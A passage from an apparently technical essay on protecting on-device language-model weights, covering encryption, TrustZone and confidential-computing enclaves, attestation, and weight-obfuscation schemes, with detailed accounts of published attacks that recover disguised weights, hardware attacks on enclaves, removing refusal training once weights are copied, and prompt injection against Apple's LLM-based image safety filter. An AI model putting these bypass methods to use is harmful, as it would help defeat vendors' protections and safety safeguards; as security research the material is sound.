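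The converted models nevertheless work less well than the original product. The developer's rebuilt version matched the output of Microsoft's library on only 10 of 19 test images. The developer estimates that about 80 percent of the discrepancy comes from the part of the library that combines text fragments into lines, which is ordinary program code and wasn't in the encrypted file. The developer got exact results on Linux by using Wine, a free program that runs Windows software on other systems, to run Microsoft's own library with the model still encrypted.

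Encryption doesn't obstruct the most accurate way to reuse the model. The surrounding code gave Microsoft some protection against conversion, but such code would probably protect a language model less, because more of what makes a language model useful is in the weights.

### What encryption is good for

Encryption does stop casual copying. Someone who comes across an encrypted model file can't read it, whereas Chrome's file was readable when Willison came across it. Most people, including most programmers, wouldn't try to get around the encryption. A competitor that wants to use someone else's model in its own product has to do much more than copy a file, and would find it harder to claim afterward that it didn't know the model was private.

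Encryption can also force attackers to repeat much of their work for each new version, if the vendor changes the key, the file format and the way the program hides the key with every release. Their copies may then be out of date by the time they finish. This works only if the changes affect what attackers use. The Python and Rust packages get around the encryption by calling Microsoft's library, so a new key alone would not break them, because the new library would decrypt the new model.

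The third benefit of encryption is legal support for a trade-secret claim and possibly for a claim under anti-circumvention law. Doctorow described that law as making it illegal to break a lock on a copyrighted work or to make a tool for breaking it. It could give a vendor a claim against the person who broke the encryption, even if that person never shared the model. Since weights may not qualify for copyright, a vendor might do better to argue that the lock protects the program code around the model, which has a much stronger case for copyright.

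Defenders of DRM often call it a speed bump, meant to stop ordinary users, not experts. Doctorow replied that ordinary users don't have to break the lock, because they can search for a copy that an expert has already unlocked. His argument applies fully to a model once someone has published its decrypted weights. Encryption no longer prevents casual copying of that version, and changing the key can't recall the published copy. Attackers still have to put work into breaking the next version, which helps most when a vendor's models improve quickly. The vendor also keeps any legal claim against the person who broke the lock, but that claim does little to stop people who only download the weights.

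## Running the whole model inside an enclave

Encryption doesn't protect a model's weights from the device's owner, because the weights must be unencrypted in working memory while the model runs. An enclave is a part of the device that the hardware isolates from the main operating system, so the weights can be unencrypted there without being exposed to an owner who controls the rest of the device. If a whole language model could run in an enclave, premise 1 of the equivalence argument, that the owner can read whatever the device stores and computes, would be false.

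Phone makers already use enclaves to keep secrets from the phones' users. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Widevine, Google's system for protecting films and television. But a language model takes up gigabytes, compared with a few bytes for a film key, and runs very slowly without the device's fastest chip.

### Two worlds on one processor

Most phones have Arm processors with a feature called TrustZone, which divides the device into a normal world and a secure world. Android and the user's apps run in the normal world. The secure world has its own minimal operating system and a few trusted apps, such as the one that protects encryption keys. A processor core runs in one world at a time and can switch only through the secure monitor, a small program with the highest privileges on the chip.

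A memory controller protects up to eight secure regions, each of which must be one unbroken block of physical memory. If software in the normal world requests an address inside one of them, the controller blocks the request, whatever privileges that software has in Android. The controller also checks requests from other chips, many of which can read memory without going through the processor. A second controller keeps the normal world from sending commands to any device marked as secure, such as a fingerprint reader.

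Android itself does little to stop a skilled owner. *OEMpocalypse Now* (Maar, 2026) describes a way for an ordinary app to gain full control of the operating system on recent flagship phones from Samsung, Oppo and others. One was a Galaxy S26 Ultra with a locked bootloader, which lets the phone start only the maker's own system. An owner with that much control could read the weights of any model running in the normal world. TrustZone is designed to protect the secure world even when the ordinary operating system is compromised, and Maar's attack does not target the secure world.

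### Releasing the key only to approved software

A vendor that sends its model's key over the network needs to know that a real enclave will receive it. Otherwise an owner could write a program that imitates an enclave and requests the key. The usual solution is attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software is running.

When the enclave starts, trusted firmware computes a fingerprint *h* of the software in it. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys, keeps the private one and publishes the other, *p*. The vendor sends a random number *n*, so that nobody can reuse an old statement. The device then produces

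*t* = Sign(*s*, (*h*, *n*, *p*)),

where *s* is a secret signing key that the manufacturer vouches for. The vendor checks the signature and compares *h* with the fingerprint of the version it approved. Only then does it send the model key *K*, encrypted with *p* so that nothing outside the enclave can read it. If the owner changes a single byte of the enclave's software, *h* changes and the vendor sends nothing.

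In *AgenTEE*, the enclave starts from a public software image that contains no secrets. It opens an encrypted connection to the model's vendor and presents its signed token, and the vendor sends back the weights. Islet, a project that brings the same technology to Android, adds sealing, which encrypts data so that only the same enclave software on the same device configuration can decrypt it. A phone could therefore pass one online check and then use the model offline.

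Both projects rely on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, a newer design whose enclaves can grow as large as memory allows and run ordinary software. No chip with this design was on sale in April 2026, so Abdollahi and colleagues used a prototype on a cheap development board. Isolation slowed their AI agents by less than 5.15 percent compared with ordinary processes. The percentage is small partly because the board had no AI chip and was slow even without the enclave. With a 1-billion-weight model, it took about 278 seconds to answer a typical chatbot query outside the enclave and about 290 seconds inside it.

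### Why a language model does not fit

TrustZone is the enclave that phones have now. In *TZ-LLM*, presented at the computer systems conference EuroSys, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) made what they call the first attempt to protect a language model's weights with it. They tested their system on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small development board with 16 gigabytes of memory and its own AI chip. Their largest model was Llama-3-8B, whose 8 billion weights take up about 8 gigabytes at 8 bits each.

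Phones usually reserve a small amount of secure memory at start-up. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts the amount at 10 to 32 megabytes, less than a twentieth of what Apple's 3-billion-weight model needs even at 2 bits per weight. A phone can run a model in this space by loading it a piece at a time, but in the paper's tests this added 473 percent to the time per token at 4 bits and 626 percent at 8 bits. Permanently reserving 8 gigabytes would take half the memory of a 16-gigabyte phone. The remaining option is to reserve the memory for each request and release it afterwards.

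Borrowing memory in the obvious way adds 11.6 seconds before Llama-3-8B can start on the user's prompt. Setting up the software that runs the model takes 2.3 seconds. Finding memory takes up to 4.2 seconds because TrustZone accepts only unbroken blocks. Free memory is scattered in small pieces, so the operating system has to move other programs' data to make room. Decryption takes 0.9 seconds, and reading 8 gigabytes from flash storage takes most of the remaining time.

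Computation is a much bigger problem. The ordinary processor takes 164 seconds to process a prompt of 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. The board's AI chip processes prompts 12.5 times as fast, but it belongs to the normal world, where apps use it for tasks such as improving photos, so secure apps can't use it.

### Loading weights just ahead of their use

The first remedy in *TZ-LLM* relies on the fixed order in which a language model uses its weights. Each layer needs only its own weights, so the enclave can start computing as soon as the first layer's weights are ready and prepare the rest in the meantime.

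Each batch of weights goes through the same steps:

1. The normal operating system finds memory directly next to the block the enclave already has.
2. It copies the encrypted weights from storage into that memory, which is still unprotected.
3. The secure world extends its fence around the new memory.
4. The enclave checks that nobody has altered the data, and decrypts it.

Most of the work happens in the normal operating system, which handles only encrypted weights. The model's key is also stored encrypted, and the secure world's operating system decrypts it only for the language-model app.

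Several of these jobs compete for the same processor cores. The scheduler runs the model's calculations whenever they are ready, and otherwise prepares the weights the model will need soonest. Wang and colleagues also cut memory allocation and decryption into short pieces, so a calculation never has to wait for a long job to finish. That change alone reduced the wait for the first token by up to 16 percent.

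After an answer, the enclave can keep some weights in memory for the next request. It frees memory from the end of the model first. This preserves the contiguous block that TrustZone requires and lets the next answer start immediately with the early layers still in memory.

The method works less well for mixture-of-experts models, because the input determines which experts are used. *TZ-LLM* loads every expert, including those it will not use. The design would need changes before it could protect Apple's 20-billion-weight model, which keeps most of its experts in flash storage.

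### Sharing the AI chip through a small driver

A driver is the program that operates a piece of hardware. The AI chip's normal driver and the parts of Linux it depends on come to more than 60,000 lines of code. Moving all of it into the secure world would add many places where a bug could put the secrets kept there at risk. Having a complete driver in each world would also add 32 milliseconds to every handover, because the driver taking over has to set the chip up again.

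Wang and colleagues split the work between two drivers. The normal driver still handles power, speed and the queue of waiting jobs. A trusted driver of about 1,000 lines only starts the enclave's jobs and detects when they finish. For each enclave job, the trusted driver puts an empty placeholder in the normal driver's queue. When the placeholder's turn comes, the normal driver hands over the chip, and the trusted driver blocks the normal world from sending the chip commands. The trusted driver then waits for any unfinished job to end before it lets the chip read secure memory. This order prevents a job that an attacker started a moment earlier from copying the weights out.

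Because the owner may have altered the normal driver, the trusted driver also numbers its jobs and does not run any job twice or out of order. An altered driver can still delay or stop the enclave's work, which would be a nuisance for an ordinary user but does not help a thief get the weights.

### What the protection costs

The overhead varies greatly depending on what it is compared with. The table gives Wang and colleagues' results for models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights on three sets of realistic prompts. They measured generation speed in a separate, fixed-length test.

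| *TZ-LLM* compared with | Wait for the first token | Generation after that |
|---|---|---|
| An unprotected system that reloads weights from flash | 5.2 to 28.3% longer | 1.3 to 4.9% slower |
| An unprotected system with all weights already in memory | 8.1 to 21.2% longer on two sets; overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times on short chats | 1.3 to 4.9% slower |
| An enclave with neither remedy | 76.1 to 90.9% shorter | 0.9 to 23.2% faster |

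The first row is the fairest comparison for a phone that can't spare the memory to keep a model loaded. Its figures are averages, though, and with 128-token prompts the wait grew by up to 55 percent. Short chats slow down most relative to a model already in memory, because there is little computation to run while the model loads.

*FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same institute, removes the slowest step. It uses a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system that decides which memory the operating system can see, to hide the model's memory one small page at a time instead of keeping the weights in TrustZone's eight unbroken regions. Getting 8 gigabytes of memory this way took 0.57 seconds, compared with 6.44 for an unbroken block. Generation was 3 percent slower on average than without protection.

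Wang and colleagues had considered and rejected this approach. In their tests, the extra memory checks slowed ordinary apps by 2 percent on average and by nearly 10 percent at worst. It also needs monitoring to keep other chips from reading the hidden pages. Wu and colleagues added the monitoring and turn the checks off when no protected model is running, so speed no longer seems a good reason to leave a model of this size outside an enclave. Other researchers save secure memory by leaving disguised weights outside the enclave, but neither of these systems needs to.

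### When the attacker owns the device

A threat model lists the attacks that a system is supposed to resist. *TZ-LLM*'s threat model assumes the attacker controls Android, every app and the normal drivers, which covers most of what an owner can do with software. It excludes side-channel attacks and physical attacks on memory, and assumes that the trusted code is sound. These limits may be tolerable for a bank's app on a stolen phone, but an owner who wants the weights can spend as long as necessary attacking the hardware.

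**Physical attacks on memory.** TrustZone controls access to memory but doesn't encrypt its contents. The model's weights are therefore unencrypted in the memory chips, and someone who reads the chips directly bypasses TrustZone's access controls. In a cold-boot attack, for example, the attacker cuts the power and reads the memory before its contents fade. Keeping early layers loaded between requests, as *TZ-LLM* does for speed, gives such an attacker more time. Wang and colleagues expect future hardware with memory encryption to solve the problem.

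Attacks on servers suggest that memory encryption will help less than hoped. In 2025, academic teams published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that use inexpensive equipment attached between a computer's processor and its memory. All three defeated enclaves on Intel server processors, and two also worked on AMD's, even though these chips encrypt their memory. Some of the attacks recovered the signing keys used for attestation. An attacker with such a key can forge an attestation for an enclave that doesn't exist, and the vendor will then send the model's decryption key to an ordinary program.

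None of the three teams tested a phone. Phone memory is usually soldered in place and often stacked on top of the processor, which makes it much harder to attach anything. But phones are vulnerable to other physical attacks. In December 2025, engineers at Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, reported taking full control of a MediaTek phone chip by firing electromagnetic pulses at it during start-up. They reached the privilege level of the secure monitor, which controls both worlds. MediaTek replied that it doesn't design this consumer chip to resist such attacks.

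A side channel is information that leaks from how a system behaves, such as how long a calculation takes. Software in the normal world of *TZ-LLM* can see how much memory each part of the model needs and how long each job on the AI chip lasts. According to Wang and colleagues, this may reveal the model's structure but not its weights, and they knew of no public case of anyone stealing an on-device language model this way. Many vendors publish the structure anyway, so this is probably the least serious of the omissions. However, an owner can repeat a measurement millions of times, which makes faint signals easier to detect.

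**Flaws in the trusted code.** *TZ-LLM* adds only about 100 lines of code to the secure world's operating system, which has about 17,000. But its security also depends on the program that runs the model, a modified version of the free software llama.cpp. This program handles the unencrypted weights and processes whatever text the owner types. If it had an exploitable bug, the secure operating system would still protect other secure apps, but the compromised program would already have access to the weights. Most users install security updates, but an owner who wants to break the enclave can leave the phone on old software and wait for others to publish a flaw in it.

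Wu and colleagues also assume that the core of the operating system is genuine when the phone starts and that attackers take it over only later. This is reasonable if the attacker is an intruder, but on some phones the owner can unlock the bootloader and start the phone with a modified system. The vendor would then have to make sure that an unlocked phone never gets the model's key.

A break-in also does more damage when the enclave holds a model. Breaking into the enclave on one phone normally exposes one person's fingerprints or payment keys, so a bank may not worry about a method that takes weeks of laboratory work and ruins a few phones. But every phone with the same model holds the same weights, so breaking into one is enough to copy them, even if each phone has its own key. An enclave can therefore make copying a model expensive and rare, which may be worthwhile for the maker, but it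 doesn't limit the damage from a single success. It also doesn't stop the phone's owner from asking the sealed model unlimited questions.

### Whom the enclave protects

In October 2026, Google announced an enclave for AI on Android called AISeal. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes it as a vault for the personal information an assistant uses, such as emails, messages and calendar entries. An assistant inside the vault could look up a user's appointments, summarize them, and send only the summary back to the main operating system. Google designed AISeal to protect personal data even if an attacker takes over all of Android.

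The vault can already hold databases, but running models in it depends on "future integrations" with AICore, the Android service that runs Gemini Nano. If Google completes that work, the model's weights may end up in memory that Android can't read. To hide the weights from the phone's owner, Google would also have to encrypt the file in storage, keep the key from anyone with an altered phone, and treat the owner as an adversary, none of which is in the announcement.

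AISeal runs in a virtual machine under Android's hypervisor, pKVM, rather than in TrustZone. pKVM has passed an evaluation at SESIP Level 5, a demanding security standard for connected devices. Google's *Android Security* calls it the first software security system for mass-market electronics to do so, and says it provides privacy and integrity for AI that handles very personal data. Ang and Jiang describe the vault as isolated by hardware, but Abdollahi and colleagues, writing about such virtual machines in general, say the isolation depends on the hypervisor, which is software that the user has to trust. A user worried about malicious apps has little reason to object, because the hypervisor is meant to protect the user from them. A device owner trying to extract a model would look for a flaw in the hypervisor or try to replace it.

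Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) also focus on user privacy in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, a piece for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. An enclave could protect users perfectly and still leave the model's file readable.

Enclaves can also serve a vendor without hiding anything. *AttestLLM* is a system that checks whether a device is running the model its maker approved. The attacker Zhang and colleagues have in mind is a reseller who replaces the built-in model with another one. The maker hides a signature in how each layer responds to certain secret inputs. The model runs in the normal world, and after every 100 tokens the enclave copies in a few randomly chosen layers and looks for the signature. If a layer fails, the device stops the model. Suppose the attacker has changed *m* of the model's *L* layers, and the enclave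 checks *k* layers in each of *r* rounds. The chance of escaping notice is

*P* = [C(*L* − *m*, *k*) / C(*L*, *k*)]ʳ,

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* layers from *a*. With 4 changed layers out of 36 and 4 checked per round, the attacker escapes one round 61 percent of the time but ten rounds only 0.7 percent of the time. The checks add 8 to 9 percent to the time per token. They would stop an owner from running a retrained model on that device, provided the operating system is honest, as the system assumes. They do nothing to stop the owner from copying the weights, which stay in ordinary memory throughout.

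There is no clear public evidence that any vendor uses an enclave to hide a shipped language model's weights from the device's owner. Chrome keeps Gemini Nano in an ordinary file. On Android, Google says it isolates AICore from most other apps and from direct internet access to keep user data private. The more telling evidence is indirect. *FlexServe* reports that existing phones reserve only a little secure memory and always assign the AI chip to the normal world. On such a phone, any language model that uses the AI chip runs outside TrustZone, where an owner who takes over the operating system can look for its weights.

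## Splitting the work between an enclave and an ordinary chip

The systems that run a whole language model in an enclave at tolerable speed let the enclave take over the device's AI chip, which requires changes deep in the operating system or beneath it. To avoid those changes, many researchers have tried leaving the AI chip in the part of the device that the owner controls and sending it disguised weights. The chip multiplies the user's input by these weights, and the enclave corrects the result using its record of how the weights were disguised.

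The split suits the way computation is distributed in a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, attribute about 66 percent of its operations to multiplying inputs by weights, about 25 percent to comparing tokens with one another, and less than 8 percent to everything else, such as rescaling the numbers between layers. The large multiplications involve nearly all of the secret weights and are the work that an enclave without an AI chip does worst. Designers therefore keep the light operations in the enclave and send the multiplications to the ordinary chip. *LoRO*, by Xiong, Sun and colleagues, describes one such design and reports an average delay 1.49 times that of unprotected inference, compared with 112 times for a model run entirely in an enclave.

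In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues describe the limited aim of these designs as downgrading the device owner's attack from white-box to black-box. The owner can still query the model without limit.

### Why a perfect mask saves nothing

Suppose a layer's weights form a matrix *W* with *n* rows and *n* columns, and the user's text has *m* tokens. The input *X* then has *m* rows of *n* numbers, and computing *XW* takes *m* × *n*² multiplications. In BERT-Base, an older small language model that researchers often use for such tests, *n* is 768, so a text of 100 tokens takes about 59 million multiplications for one such matrix.

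To hide *W* completely, the enclave could add a matrix *R* of the same size, full of random numbers, and send the chip *W* + *R*. The chip returns

*X*(*W* + *R*) = *XW* + *XR*,

and the enclave subtracts *XR* to get the right answer. But *R* is as large as *W* and has no pattern that would make it easier to work with, so computing *XR* takes another 59 million multiplications. The enclave could have computed *XW* itself with the same effort and sent nothing out. It can't prepare *XR* in advance either, because *X* depends on what the user types.

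The enclave also has to hide the input *X*, because anyone who sees enough inputs to a multiplication, along with the true outputs, can solve for the weights. It usually does this by adding noise and later subtracting the noise's effect. Computing the effect of fresh noise every time is too slow. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) explain in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that designers instead prepare a small stock of noise when the system starts, with its effects already computed, and mix it in new random proportions for each use. Because every mixture comes from the same small stock, someone who records enough of them can separate the noise from the data. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B this way in about 6 minutes.

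### Four disguises that are cheap to undo

A disguise is useful only if undoing it takes much less work than the multiplication it protects. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues found that seven published systems disguise their weights with only four operations, alone or in combination. The table shows how long each operation took to undo in their prototype, for one 768-by-768 matrix and 768 tokens.

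| Disguise | What the chip receives | How the enclave undoes it | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask *S*, a matrix that is zero almost everywhere | *W* + *S* | Subtracts *XS* | 7.4 ms |
| Low-rank mask *L* = *AB*ᵀ, where *A* and *B* have only *r* columns each | *W* + *L* | Subtracts (*XA*)*B*ᵀ | 5.9 ms for *r* = 2 |
| Column scaling *D*, which multiplies each column by its own number | *WD* | Divides each column of the result by that number | 0.9 ms |
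| Column permutation *Π*, which shuffles the columns | *WΠ* | Puts the columns of the result back in order | 4.1 ms |

The low-rank mask can change every weight in the matrix, so it looks much like the fully random *R*. But all its columns are combinations of the same *r* columns, so the enclave can multiply by two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, in turn. This takes 2*mnr* multiplications, which for *n* = 768 and *r* = 2 is about half a percent of the work of computing *XW*.

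Existing systems mostly rely on a single disguise. NNSplitter uses a very sparse mask that changes about 0.002 percent of the weights. LoRO uses a low-rank mask, and TransLinkGuard shuffles columns. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, TSQP sends the quantized 8-bit weights to the ordinary chip and keeps the scale factors needed to interpret the results in the enclave. Zhou and colleagues treat this as column scaling. ArrowCloak, proposed by Wang, Dong and colleagues, combines scaling, shuffling and a low-rank mask.

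Stacking the disguises in different orders adds less variety than it seems to. Shuffling columns and then scaling them has the same effect as scaling them by suitably reordered numbers and then shuffling. Two low-rank masks add up to another low-rank mask, and two sparse masks to another sparse one. Zhou and colleagues proved that every combination cheap enough to be useful can be written as

*W̃* = (*W* + *S* + *L*)*DΠ*,

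where *W̃* is what the chip receives. The enclave recovers the correct output from

*XW* = *XW̃Π*⁻¹*D*⁻¹ − *XS* − *XL*.

An attack that works on this general form should therefore work on any system built from the four operations, including future ones.

### A two-column example

In a small example, the matrix *W* has the columns (3, 1) and (1, 2). The enclave multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 5, then swaps them, so the chip receives (5, 10) and (6, 2).

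If the input is (1, 1), the correct outputs are 3 + 1 = 4 and 1 + 2 = 3. The chip returns 15 and 8. The enclave swaps these to get 8 and 15, divides by 2 and 5, and gets 4 and 3. The chip does all the multiplication by weights without holding the original columns.

Each column of a matrix can be drawn as an arrow from the origin. Scaling changes an arrow's length and shuffling changes its place in the list, but neither changes its direction. The arrow to (5, 10) is five times as long as the arrow to (1, 2) and points in the same direction, even though (5, 10) and (6, 2) look nothing like the original matrix at first sight.

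The directions would tell an attacker little if there were nothing to compare them with. Often there is, because training a model from scratch is expensive and many companies instead fine-tune a public one, continuing its training on their own data. Suppose the public base model has the columns (3, 1.1) and (1, 1.9), and fine-tuning has nudged them to (3, 1) and (1, 2). The usual measure of how closely two arrows *a* and *b* agree in direction is their cosine similarity,

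cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.

| | Base column (3, 1.1) | Base column (1, 1.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised column (5, 10) | 0.728 | 0.9998 |
| Disguised column (6, 2) | 0.9996 | 0.722 |

The comparison shows that (5, 10) came from the base column (1, 1.9) and (6, 2) from (3, 1.1), which undoes the shuffle. Only the columns' lengths are still unknown, and the base model's lengths approximate them well.

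The match is even clearer in a real model, because arrows in a space of hundreds of dimensions rarely point the same way by chance. Wang, Dong and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with their public bases using cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity. The average distance between a column and its original was 0.0006, while the next-closest column was 0.80 away and a random one 0.995. A company can't easily make its model less like the base, because fine-tuning builds on what the base already does well.

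### Hiding the directions

ArrowCloak was meant to solve this problem. Before shuffling, it replaces each column *w* with *pw* + *qv*, where *v* is a secret vector shared by all the columns and *p* and *q* are secret numbers that differ from column to column. This changes each column's direction by a different amount. The enclave must do one small extra multiplication, *Xv*. In the tests in *Game of Arrows*, ArrowCloak reduced the direction-matching attack almost to the level of black-box access. *Amulet* (2025) puts ArrowCloak's delay at roughly 1.5 times TSQP's.

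Wang, Dong and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights would be as hard as Learning with Errors, the problem of solving a large set of equations that contain small random errors. Much of modern cryptography relies on the difficulty of this problem. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that the argument runs in the wrong direction. Showing that ArrowCloak is as hard to break requires proving that anyone who could break it could also solve Learning with Errors. Wang, Dong and colleagues had only rewritten ArrowCloak's equation so that it looked like Learning with Errors.

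ArrowCloak's proof was faulty, and its disguise was also weak. It pushes every column along the same line, leaving whatever lies at right angles to that line unchanged. Similarly, if everyone in a crowd moves north or south by a secret distance, their east–west positions can still identify them. In BERT-Base, ArrowCloak disturbs one dimension out of 768. Liu and colleagues matched at least 99.92 percent of the columns correctly in each of six fine-tuned models. The classifiers they rebuilt gave the same answer as the originals on 94 to 99.5 percent of test inputs, and the attack on BERT-Base took under 12 seconds.

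The natural fix is to raise the rank *r* of the mask, which pushes the columns along many lines at once. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-Base, with the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They also counted the operations the enclave would need to undo the mask, as a share of those it would need to do all the protected multiplications itself.

| Rank of the mask | Enclave's work, compared with doing everything inside | Rebuilt model's agreement with the original |
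|---|---|---|
| 1 (ArrowCloak) | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 95.5% |
| 128 | 25% | 90.0% |
| 256 | 50% | 74.4% |
| 512 | 100% | 48.1% |

Agreement of 48 percent on a two-way task is no better than guessing, so the mask starts to work at rank 512. At that rank, the enclave does as much arithmetic as it would if it sent nothing to the ordinary chip, which is the same problem that made the fully random mask useless.

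### Testing all four disguises together

ArrowCloak had no sparse mask. Zhou and colleagues argue that even using all four disguises at once does not cover the gaps each one leaves, because enough of each column's direction survives for an attacker to recognize it. Scaling and shuffling preserve the columns' directions. A sparse mask leaves almost every weight unchanged, so it barely changes a column's direction, and a low-rank mask leaves most dimensions untouched.

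They tested this on four models: BERT-Base, the image classifier ViT-Base, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the larger with 1.54 billion weights. They fine-tuned these on four public datasets, in ten model-dataset combinations. Three of the datasets are for language tasks with two or three possible answers, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and the fourth is for sorting photographs by subject into 100 categories. They then disguised each model's weights in six ways, using NNSplitter, LoRO, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak and the general form, and tried to build a surrogate model from what would be visible on the ordinary chip.

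| What the attacker starts from | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The public base model (black-box access) | 62.5% |
| The disguised weights, used as they are | about 40% |
| Weights recovered from behind the disguise | 90.0 to 90.6%, depending on the disguise |
| The true weights | 91.1% |

In every row, the attacker could also train on up to 1 percent of the task's data. An attacker who simply copies the disguised weights does worse than one who ignores them, so the disguises do stop naive theft. But they made almost no difference against the full attack. Across all 60 combinations of model, dataset and disguise, the surrogate's accuracy was never more than three percentage points below what the true weights gave.

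Several of these systems change the disguise regularly, but Zhou and colleagues conclude that frequent changes can weaken the protection. The underlying weights stay the same, so each new disguise gives the device's owner another view of them. Zhou and colleagues compare several of these views to recover information that no single one reveals.

### How far the result reaches

The attack depends on a public base model. When Liu and colleagues compared a disguised GPT-2 with an independently trained version, they matched only 0.09 percent of the columns, and the rebuilt classifier did little better than guessing. Keeping the base model's name secret would not help much, because the right base was easy to tell from the wrong one when they tried both. A maker that trains a model from scratch and publishes no relative of it is better protected. Gemini Nano 4 would be more exposed because it has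 an open relative, Gemma 4. A leaked older version could perhaps also serve as the base, if the maker had trained the new version from it.

Some schemes of this kind fail to protect even a model with no public relative. The attack by Saini and colleagues on reused noise needs no base model, and they report that it scales to models with 405 billion weights.

The limit of 1 percent of the task data, about 670 sentences for the film reviews, affects both sides of the comparison. The public base version of the smaller Qwen model, trained on only those sentences, reached 51 percent accuracy, which is essentially guessing. But a device owner can run as many sentences as they like through the model on the device and train on its answers. The 62.5 percent figure therefore probably understates what a patient owner could achieve against a perfectly sealed model, and there may have been less for the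 disguises to protect than the table suggests.

None of the tasks involves generating text, although that is mostly what people use on-device language models for. Since the attack recovers the model's weights, there is no obvious reason it should fail on a model that generates text. But small errors in the weights might matter more there, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Liu and colleagues saw something similar with a model that draws emoji in many small steps. The rebuilt version drew the right subject but got accessories and background patterns wrong, which they attribute to small errors accumulating across steps.

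The main comparison also uses a single run of each combination, and it tests only how each system disguises its weights. The attacker in these experiments follows the protocol and never attacks the enclave itself, but the owner of a real device could do otherwise on both counts.

### Newer disguises, and keeping the private part inside

Zhou and colleagues propose their own disguise, in which each column the chip receives is a mixture of two original columns. A similar step mixes the rows, so no original direction is left intact. Against this disguise, their attack produced surrogates with an average accuracy of 62.2 percent, about the same as with black-box access. However, the surrogate for the smaller Qwen model on film reviews was almost 16 points more accurate than with black-box access, while the one for ViT-Base was 15 points less accurate.

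They tested the new disguise with the same attack as before, without adapting the attack to it, and they say they claim no general security for the disguise. The history of these systems suggests that an adapted attack is the test that matters. ArrowCloak also came close to the black-box level against the attack it was designed to resist, but it was broken after about a year.

*SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, also mixes columns but focuses mainly on speed. Most split designs pass data between the enclave and the chip at every layer, which can take far longer than the calculation. In Zhou and colleagues' prototype, one of BERT-Base's 12 blocks of layers took 923 milliseconds under ArrowCloak, of which the graphics card spent about 6 milliseconds computing. The prototype was written in Python, and a better-engineered system would waste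 less time. SLIM lets disguised results pass through several layers before they return to the enclave, and reports speedups of up to 13.8 times over earlier disguises.

Stronger masks need equipment that no phone has. *Maverick* (2026) reports a test of MOSAIC, a system that masks weights much more heavily. The masked weights took up about 290 gigabytes and filled three untrusted data-center graphics cards. A fourth, trusted card removed the masks. The untrusted cards needed 479 milliseconds per token.

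Another approach keeps all the secret weights in the enclave, so none need to be disguised. The earliest split designs kept some layers in the enclave and left the rest outside unprotected, and Zhang, Gong and colleagues found that this exposed too much. Their alternative, TEESlice, separates the model before training. A public base model, which needs no protection, runs on the ordinary chip, and the maker's private training affects only small added parts that stay in the enclave. This would suit a product in which several features share one base and differ only in their adapters, provided the maker doesn't mind the base being public. The constant exchanges between the enclave and the chip still cause delay. In *AegisGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the delay as excessive when every adapter is in the enclave, and protect only the adapters that would help a thief most.

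*SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) keeps more of the model inside the enclave, including the adapters and most of the large multiplications that other designs send out. On a desktop PC, a version of LLaMA-2 cut down to four layers produced 8.4 tokens a second, compared with 1.8 when everything ran in the enclave and 17.4 on the graphics card alone. To test security, Nayan and colleagues trained a surrogate model on the original model's answers, which they had deliberately blurred. The surrogate did poorly, but this only tested black-box access, where an attacker sees just the answers. They did not test what the device's owner could learn by watching the graphics card, which is the risk that splitting a model creates.

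## Filters, refusals and retraining on the owner's device

Makers hide a model's weights partly to keep people from removing its safeguards. Under premise 3 of the equivalence argument, anyone with a copy of the weights can remove the safeguards. How far that is true depends on where the maker put them.

A safety filter runs outside the model, while refusal training changes the model's weights. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model doesn't contain it. The table shows what a device owner can do about each safeguard by controlling only the software around the model, and what more the owner can do with access to the weights.

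| Safeguard | With control of the software | What the weights add |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | Read it, skip it or replace it | A way to run the model elsewhere, with no filter at all |
| Refusal training | Reword requests, and choose exactly what text reaches the model | Removal of most refusals |
| Missing knowledge | Supply the information in the prompt | A chance to teach the model, for someone who has the material |

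### Apple's prompts and safety rules

In the summer of 2024, a Reddit user called devanxd2000 found what appeared to be the prompts for Apple Intelligence in the system files of a test version of macOS 15.1. Apple had stored these instructions, which the operating system puts before a user's request, in plain text. Willison (2024) reproduced two of them in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1*. One is for improving an email reply in at most 50 words, and includes the instruction "Do not hallucinate." The other is for labeling a request for a picture as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, listing which of 12 categories it falls into, including gore, hate and weapons.

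The picture prompt uses a language model as a safety filter. Willison expected people to trick the filter easily. The model receives the user's request and Apple's instructions as one piece of text, so a request can include instructions of its own. Knowing the exact wording of Apple's instructions makes such an attack easier to plan, though a patient attacker could probably manage without it.

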